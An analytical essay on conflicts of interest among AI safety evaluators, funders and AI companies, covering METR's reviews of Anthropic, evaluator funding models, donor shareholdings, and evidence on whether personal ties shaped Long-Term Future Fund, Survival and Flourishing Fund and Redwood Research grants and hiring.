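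Bak-Coleman also raised the problem of family ties, using a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, one of its founders, and leaves to assess the company with money from their father's charity. During the assessment, his sister offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman thought no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this, though an honest evaluator could still report the whole arrangement under the standard's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts.

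Personal ties matter more when readers can't see the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the November assessment, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. Readers had to trust METR's account of how it weighed evidence they couldn't see, knowing that one of the people involved might soon work for Anthropic.

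METR had more freedom than in earlier reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's spring review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and still had that power over the lighter October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact either time. The spring review's appendix on process explains the nondisclosure agreement and the veto in detail but does not discuss the reviewers' personal ties.

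### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator with no friends at a company can still depend on it for money. Three of the groups involved have handled this differently.

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading companies or at their direction. This rule would stop an Anthropic employee whose spouse or friend works at METR from supporting it out of their salary. METR does use large numbers of free tokens, the units in which the companies sell access to their models. Gyges pointed out that these would cost millions of dollars to buy. The companies can stop supplying both the tokens and the access METR needs for its next assessment.

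Apollo Research, another evaluator, charges companies a market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids fees that depend on the outcome and rules out other grants or investments from organisations Apollo expects to evaluate. It also requires anyone with a financial interest in the evaluated organisation to step aside. The published rules cover only money and misrepresentation, so they don't settle whether an evaluator must step aside if their partner works at the company but owns no shares in it.

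Accenture, the consulting firm, is the third. Anthropic pays it to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends in AI safety than METR's do, but Accenture has a financial incentive to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic also wants evaluators with expertise, including in how models can behave differently when tested, and people with this expertise often acquired it in the same small field. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2016 about grantmakers and their friends.

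### Donors who own part of the industry

Some donors who support AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Gyges described Coefficient Giving's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as investors in Anthropic too. METR lists recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support.

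The second route Gyges traced involves METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an organisation Open Philanthropy had funded. METR later received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspected that everyone involved had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted that this was impossible to prove. Even if it were true, it would show only that Coefficient wanted METR to have the money. For the financial interest to matter, Moskovitz and Tuna would also need to want a favourable verdict on Anthropic, and METR would need to know or guess that they did.

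These holdings are easier to deal with than a marriage. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now give such stakes away by default, which should answer much of this criticism for future investments. Bak-Coleman expected such replies and thought they missed the point, because he was criticising a structure in which the same few people fund both the companies and their critics. His objection has some merit as a concern about public trust, but it is weaker as a prediction of bias, because a donor who has given their shares away no longer profits from a lenient report.

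An AI company can also invest in an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its shares, it now partly owns a company that is examining its rival. Bak-Coleman noted that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the arrangement. Two American heart associations treat ties to a competitor as a conflict when they write medical guidelines. Panel members with such ties can join the discussion but not vote, which is a form of weak recusal.

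### One social circle?

By late 2026 several critics had combined these ties into a larger accusation. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures". Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies and that other people should take the lead.

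The connections Bak-Coleman mapped are real, but most of them are jobs and grants. One of his main examples is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at the funder Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. A diagram of employers and donors can't show whether Hedley made friends at all of those places or at none, but readers can easily infer friendships from it.

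The distinction matters in practice because each kind of tie needs a different remedy.

| Kind of tie | Documented example | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president | Disclose it, and take no part in decisions that affect the company |
| Career | A METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic | Leave the assessment, or wait before taking the job |
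| Donor's holdings | Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic | Sell the shares or give them away |

People also disagree about how far METR draws on the existing AI safety community. In an online discussion of its hiring, someone who recruits for METR thought only two or three of its staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant recognised about half the names on its staff page as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, because someone can spend years at the same events and offices without having a full-time technical safety job. The second count is probably more relevant to conflicts of interest.

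Nolan reported that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, which is the best evidence for a shared circle. The same article also provides the best evidence that the circle has split. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and the speakers included a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," said Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight and used to work at OpenAI.

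Adler's criticism counts against the assumption that people in these networks protect one another, since he comes from an organisation on Bak-Coleman's map. It does not quite prove his independence, because his former employer competes with Anthropic. Anthropic replied to Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre of its work and hoped to make companies compete on safety.

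METR has also criticized Anthropic. In its spring review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Five at first gave answers suggesting that the model might soon be able to replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought the follow-up could have pushed people towards safer-sounding answers, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. It also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's claim that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate.

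In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A group that only wanted to please its friends would be unlikely to have written this. A sceptic could still point out that METR accepted the main conclusion both times, and that friendship might soften a verdict without suppressing every criticism. But METR may equally have accepted the conclusion because it was right.

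In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gave a reason such arguments are hard to settle. Cotra works at METR and once worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, but she was writing in a personal capacity. She thought talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can test a company's figures against bank records, but an AI evaluator has to rely much more on judgment, which is what a friendship is most likely to affect.

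Her answer was to make more of the evidence public so that people outside the circle could reach their own conclusions. Gyges suggested a more immediate step, which was for METR to hire an accounting firm to examine its staff's conflicts and publish the result. METR would then have an actual outsider's opinion instead of its own guess about what a reasonable outsider would think. The firm could report how many ties it had found and how serious they were without naming anybody's partner or housemate. The review would not, however, help anyone interpret the evidence Anthropic had withheld.

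## Whether the ties distorted grants and hiring

A list of every personal tie between METR's staff and Anthropic's would not show whether any of those ties had changed a decision, and the same is true for funders. To find out whether ties distorted grants, someone has to compare how a fund treated its grantmakers' friends with how it treated similar applicants they didn't know.

### What would count as evidence

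The clearest sign of distortion would be a fund that accepts connected applicants more often than strangers with equally good applications. A fund that lowers its standards for friends should also see more of their projects fail, and strangers it refused might do excellent work with other funding.

Success rates are easy to misread, though. Suppose a fund requires strangers to have at least a 50% chance of success but accepts friends with a 30% chance, and makes these grants:

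| Grants | Number | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong projects by friends | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Weak projects by friends | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Projects by strangers | 10 | 60% | 6 |

The friends succeed 70% of the time and the strangers 60%, even though the fund favours its friends by giving them four weak grants that strangers would not have received. Success rates can also make a fair fund look biased. A fund that holds everyone to the same 50% standard will have worse results with friends if most of their projects only just meet it. An evaluator therefore needs to look at the grants that barely passed, using the votes or scores from the time of the decision.

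Friends may also succeed because of the tie. A grantmaker can introduce a friend to an employer, renew their grant or judge their results generously. An evaluator who counts a job at an AI safety organisation as a success is partly measuring the grantee's connections there.

### Ties in the Long-Term Future Fund's reports

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 reports are unusually useful because individual managers signed the write-ups and declared some of their ties. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, Oliver Habryka said the write-ups described a manager's conflict if that manager's vote had mattered to the decision. The write-ups therefore omit ties that led a manager to withdraw, but include those most likely to have affected a grant.

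The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report covers 13 grants totaling $415,697. Alex Zhu, one of the fund's managers, wrote up four of them and declared a tie in three of those.

| Grantee | Amount | Tie that Zhu declared |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Lynn, to learn technical skills for AI safety | $23,000 | Was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him at the time of the grant |
| Roam Research, for note-taking software | $10,000 | Its chief executive was a friend and former housemate |
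| Alexander Siegenfeld, for independent research | $20,000 | Friend since their undergraduate years |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, for independent research | $30,000 | None |

Zhu recommended Lynn as smart, productive and altruistic, but did not yet know what projects he would pursue. To compensate for the conflict, the fund published a second assessment by Habryka, who pointed to Lynn's results in mathematics competitions and his work on summer programmes for gifted students. Readers could check some of this evidence, but Habryka had also met Lynn before and already thought well of him. The grant is equally consistent with favouritism and with two people recognising a talented student they happened to know.

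The Roam Research grant looks less like a simple favour. Zhu had doubted that the software would ever attract active users, and changed his mind after seeing its progress. But he had been talking to the chief executive on and off for a year, and few applicants get that long to win over a sceptical grantmaker. By the time of the report he had switched to the software and was recommending it to friends. That is a good sign for the project, but one success cannot show whether the fund would have given a stranger the same chance.

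Habryka also knew some grantees through work. He had come across one while working at CEA and had seen another organise events, and a third had helped with every conference he ran. He presented this as evidence of their ability. Including Zhu's friends, at least six of the 13 grants, and about 45% of the money, went to people already known to whoever wrote up the grant.

That share means little without the same figure for rejected applicants, even though it looks high. Acquaintances had no advantage if half of all applicants knew a manager, but if a tenth did, they had a very large one, which better applications might explain. The fund did not reveal who had applied, so outsiders cannot tell which was the case.

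### The case for funding insiders

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report covers a larger round of $875,150 for 21 grantees. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave nearly the same reasons for each: their research directions were promising, and he learned a lot from talking to them. One of them, Anand Srinivasan, had founded a software company with Zhu and spent two years as its chief technology officer. Zhu mentioned this when describing Srinivasan's career, without the "potential conflict of interest" label he used in August.

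Zhu also cited a MIRI researcher's recommendation for one of the other two, but not for Srinivasan, his former business partner. He said MIRI's researchers would assess the work of all three, but readers had little except his word that Srinivasan deserved the money. However, he cited no outside recommendation for the third researcher either, with whom he declared no tie, so he may simply have trusted his own impressions of everyone.

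Habryka openly favoured an insider in at least one case. He recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had recently left an AI safety organisation, partly because she had already shown she was trustworthy. He argued that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn the same trust, so helping McCaslin find the right place would take fewer resources. This shows that belonging to the network counted in a funding decision, but not that the decision was bad, since checking strangers takes effort, especially for part-time managers. The policy still disadvantages outsiders, because a grant is one of the ways they could earn trust.

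Some grants went to strangers or near-strangers. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 in April to study AI safety, although Habryka did not know Lummis well and felt less sure of this grant than of any other he recommended. Habryka would have talked to Lummis in person if he had had slightly more time. He was comfortable with less checking partly because the grant was the smallest of the round. A grantmaker who works this way will tend to feel most confident about people he has met, even if he does not want to favour them.

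Word-of-mouth information can also be wrong. In August Habryka approved $41,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, and then found that some of the feedback he had heard was about a different event with some of the same organisers. He had meant to talk to the organisers before renewing the grant, but ran out of time. The case shows how heavily busy managers could rely on reputation, but it isn't evidence of favouritism, since Habryka declared no personal tie to the organisers.

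### Who applied and who checked

One reader of the August report pointed out that most of the independent AI safety researchers in the two rounds had little or no presence online, and that the people who seemed most promising from their public writing were not on the list. Habryka said he was usually excited when such people applied, but that few did. Some grantees had come to the fund because Zhu did "a lot of networking" with people interested in AI alignment.

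So personal connections affected who applied, before anyone compared applications. Another commenter thought that people who attended private research retreats or visited the main institutes were better on average than people who posted online, which would mean Zhu was looking in the right place. The first commenter replied that access was part of the problem, because nobody had invited them to some workshops and others cost too much to travel to.

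An applicant the fund had turned down also joined the discussion. They had given no references because they knew few people in the research community. They also admitted that they had put little effort into the application, hadn't needed the money, and had no public work at the time. Any of these could explain the rejection, so this case doesn't show whether the applicant lost out for lack of connections.

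CEA had to approve the fund's recommendations, and it did not approve two from the April round. It refused one, first because it did not meet the legal requirements and later because it fell outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor paid for that grant, and a private donor offered to pay for the other before CEA had decided on it. CEA's review did keep the fund from paying for these grants, but for reasons unrelated to friendship.

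Outsiders had less to examine after 2019. Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* report for the November 2019 round explained grants only briefly because the managers lacked the time to write more. One forum commenter had already worried that having to defend so many detailed write-ups, sometimes against rude critics, would discourage the fund from writing them.

### How the grants turned out

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the outcomes of the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two community forums, consulted few other people, and compared the results with what each grant had seemed likely to achieve.

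| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40% and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund practising hits-based giving. The figure depends heavily on six grants for which there was very little information. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown grants succeeded, the rate would be 74%. The unknown grants were bigger, averaging about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but after following up on some grants, he learned that the grantees had produced work that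 was unpublished or hard to find.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. If that holds generally, a fund should give a lot of weight to past work, which strangers can show as easily as friends. Doing so would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

The evaluation cannot test for favouritism, because it did not separate grants to friends from the others. It also stopped before August 2019, when Zhu declared his three ties. Sempere left out five more grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. They were worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money in the two rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the evaluation, had received $70,000 in the April round. Sempere did not name the five grants or publish most of the individual assessments, because a harsh and possibly mistaken public verdict could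 hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk.

Even with the ties marked, 23 grants would be far too few to compare grants to friends with other grants. If grants to friends succeeded 35% of the time and other grants 50%, a study would need about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Long-Term Future Fund eventually made more than 820 grants, so its complete records might be large enough if someone knew which managers had ties to which grantees.

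### A recommender's view

Zvi Mowshowitz advised applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that it helped to associate with insiders. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, written after his first round in 2021, he also worried more broadly that effective altruism was producing an increasingly political and "insider-biased system". He disagreed deeply with the movement and said he was not trying to justify all of his concerns there. His opinion deserves some weight because he took part in the decisions. It is consistent with distortion, but he did not count how often insiders won or compare them with similar outsiders.

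His later posts suggest that favouritism would have become more harmful over time. He recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that in 2021 he saw few great opportunities and could fund as many good ones as he found. A weak grant to an insider would have wasted money, but it probably wouldn't have kept a stranger with a good project from being funded. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. The same weak grant would then have taken funding away from a good project.

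Outsiders would also struggle to agree on which applications were equally good. Mowshowitz explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders judge how well a charity serves the goals of Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor. An applicant who shares Tallinn's views may do well for that reason and may also be more likely to know the recommenders.

### Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy

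The most detailed public allegation about personal ties and a large AI safety grant concerns Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021. In March 2023, a group that included two technical AI safety researchers published *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* anonymously because they thought signing it would be professionally unwise. They had sent Redwood a draft first.

The critics alleged that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and that a Redwood board member was married to another grantmaker there. They did not name these people or say what kind of relationships the leaders had. They also reported that a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy sat on Redwood's board, and that many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, a shared office that Redwood then ran and Open Philanthropy paid for.

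Redwood had received $20 million from Open Philanthropy. The first $10 million came in 2021, when, according to the critics, Redwood had little or no track record beyond its founders' reputation. Some of that reputation came from two people who knew the subject well and may have been right, but who were not disinterested because they had ties to Redwood or its funder. Paul Christiano, who praised Redwood when it launched, sat on its board and had proposed one of its first projects. Ajeya Cotra, who praised its engineering, worked for Open Philanthropy.

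The critics argued that Redwood was expensive by comparing it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. They calculated that Redwood had 3.5 times the laboratory's funding without producing 3.5 times as much. That ratio seems to include funding for the Constellation office, which was about a third of Redwood's total. Without it, Redwood received about $7 million a year against the laboratory's $3 million, or 2.3 times as much. The critics acknowledged that Redwood compared better by headcount, since only about half of the laboratory's researchers worked on extreme risks from AI. Redwood also paid two to three times academic salaries.

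The critics judged Redwood's best paper no more impressive than work by two independent researchers or two doctoral students. Neel Nanda, one of those independent researchers, called this "a poor and somewhat unfair argument". Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, thought the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years.

Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, agreed that its output had been too low and said its worst mistake had been growing too fast. He added that Holden Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about this several times. If so, personal ties did not stop Open Philanthropy's staff from criticising Redwood. Open Philanthropy still gave Redwood a second $10 million in 2022, though Thomas did not say whether the warnings came before the grant. Another commenter pointed out that his reply did not address the alleged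 relationships.

A different commenter asked who the people were, whether the relationships existed when Open Philanthropy made the grants, and whether those grantmakers could have influenced them. The critics had not provided these details, which are needed to judge the allegation. A large early grant to a new organisation with close ties to its funder is consistent with favouritism, but a funder that practises hits-based giving might have made the same grant to strangers with similar skills. Redwood had also attracted $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a promise of $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, which suggests that its appeal did not depend entirely on Open Philanthropy's staff. But those funders moved in the same circles, so their support is not fully independent.

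The critics argued more convincingly that Redwood, which had published only part of its research, had little reason to publish more for funders' sake, because its main funder could learn about the rest through the board and the shared office. They estimated that writing up a project takes 10–20% of the work. A grantee without such access has to publish to persuade a funder, which also lets outsiders judge the work. If the funder relies on a close relationship instead, outsiders can't tell whether it judged well.

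The critics' interests were also hard to check. They admitted that readers should not assume they had nothing to gain, and someone demanded in another forum post that they disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest.

### Academics who waited

In the discussion of Redwood, Steinhardt also said he was glad that Redwood existed but disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some outsiders, academics whom he considered obvious choices. He attributed this to a bias against academia. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that Steinhardt had sent a list of such people in late 2022, when the grantmaker was working full time on applications from groups that had lost money in FTX's collapse. The grantmaker said they had not rejected anyone on the list but should have contacted at least a few of those people sooner. The grantmaker also expected to end up agreeing with many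 of Steinhardt's assessments.

Nanda argued that funding Redwood had not taken money away from these academics, because Open Philanthropy had more than it knew how to spend and was short of time to evaluate grants. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had probably taken up more of that time than most grantees. If he was right, a funder's close relationship with one grantee can leave less time to evaluate strangers, even when there is plenty of money. The delay is consistent with that, but the FTX emergency and a simple disagreement about the value of academic research explain it at least as well.

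### Hiring through acquaintances

Redwood's critics said it recruited almost exclusively from the effective altruism movement. They blamed its lack of senior machine learning researchers for two disruptive changes of direction that led to several people losing their jobs. They thought Redwood could have avoided these changes by consulting more people outside its circle. Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed earlier research and talked to relevant experts before starting the project the critics objected to most.

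Judging people by their credentials has problems too, because someone who knows a candidate can notice ability that a CV leaves out. The critics thought that Redwood's chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had limited research experience in machine learning. Steinhardt, who had seen his work, rated him about as highly as a research scientist at a top university, and some of the critics then revised their opinion. But Steinhardt was also an adviser to Redwood.

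Work tests are one way to check such impressions. In EA Funds' anonymised tests in 2021, the people its own contacts had recommended did better than the other candidates, which is the best evidence here that acquaintances can recognise talent. But all the candidates had been nominated, so the tests could not show how well someone with no connections would have done.

A trial period is a weaker check because the assessors know whose work they are judging. In 2020, after Zhu left, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund appointed two new managers with backgrounds in AI safety research, following a search and one trial round each (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Redwood's trials could last up to four months, according to its critics, and some people found the uncertainty stressful. A long trial reveals more about someone's work, but it gives colleagues time to become friends with them and favours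 candidates who can afford to wait.

A commenter from the evaluation team that later became METR, who described herself as socially very close to Redwood, said that Redwood's training and recruitment efforts had been the team's largest single source of staff. The team had gained three employees and two people on trial this way. This is not evidence of unfair hiring, because a programme that teaches useful skills should produce good candidates. But whoever chose the participants also influenced who would later evaluate AI companies.

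Some people may never become candidates. The critics knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, considered leaving or turned down work there because of its culture and lack of diversity. They had also heard from five to ten people who felt that others in and around Constellation saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues. The commenter from the evaluation team said she felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never had that experience there. These accounts are consistent with an employer losing good people because of its social life, but they cannot show how many it lost or whether the people it hired instead were worse.

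### The records an outside test would need

Funders and employers have most of the missing information, including the rejected applications and the ties that staff reported only to colleagues. Without it, outsiders cannot compare connected applicants with equally good applicants who had no ties.

A funder could compare how it treated friends and strangers without revealing anyone's private relationships. It could remove the names from a few hundred old applications, both successful and rejected, and pay researchers from outside the field to score them again. Someone bound by confidentiality could then match the new scores with the original votes and the recorded ties. If the fund had accepted friends with lower scores than strangers it rejected, it could check whether the friends' projects had turned out better. The rescoring would work poorly for applicants whose main strength was something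 only a friend knew, and managers may not have recorded every tie.
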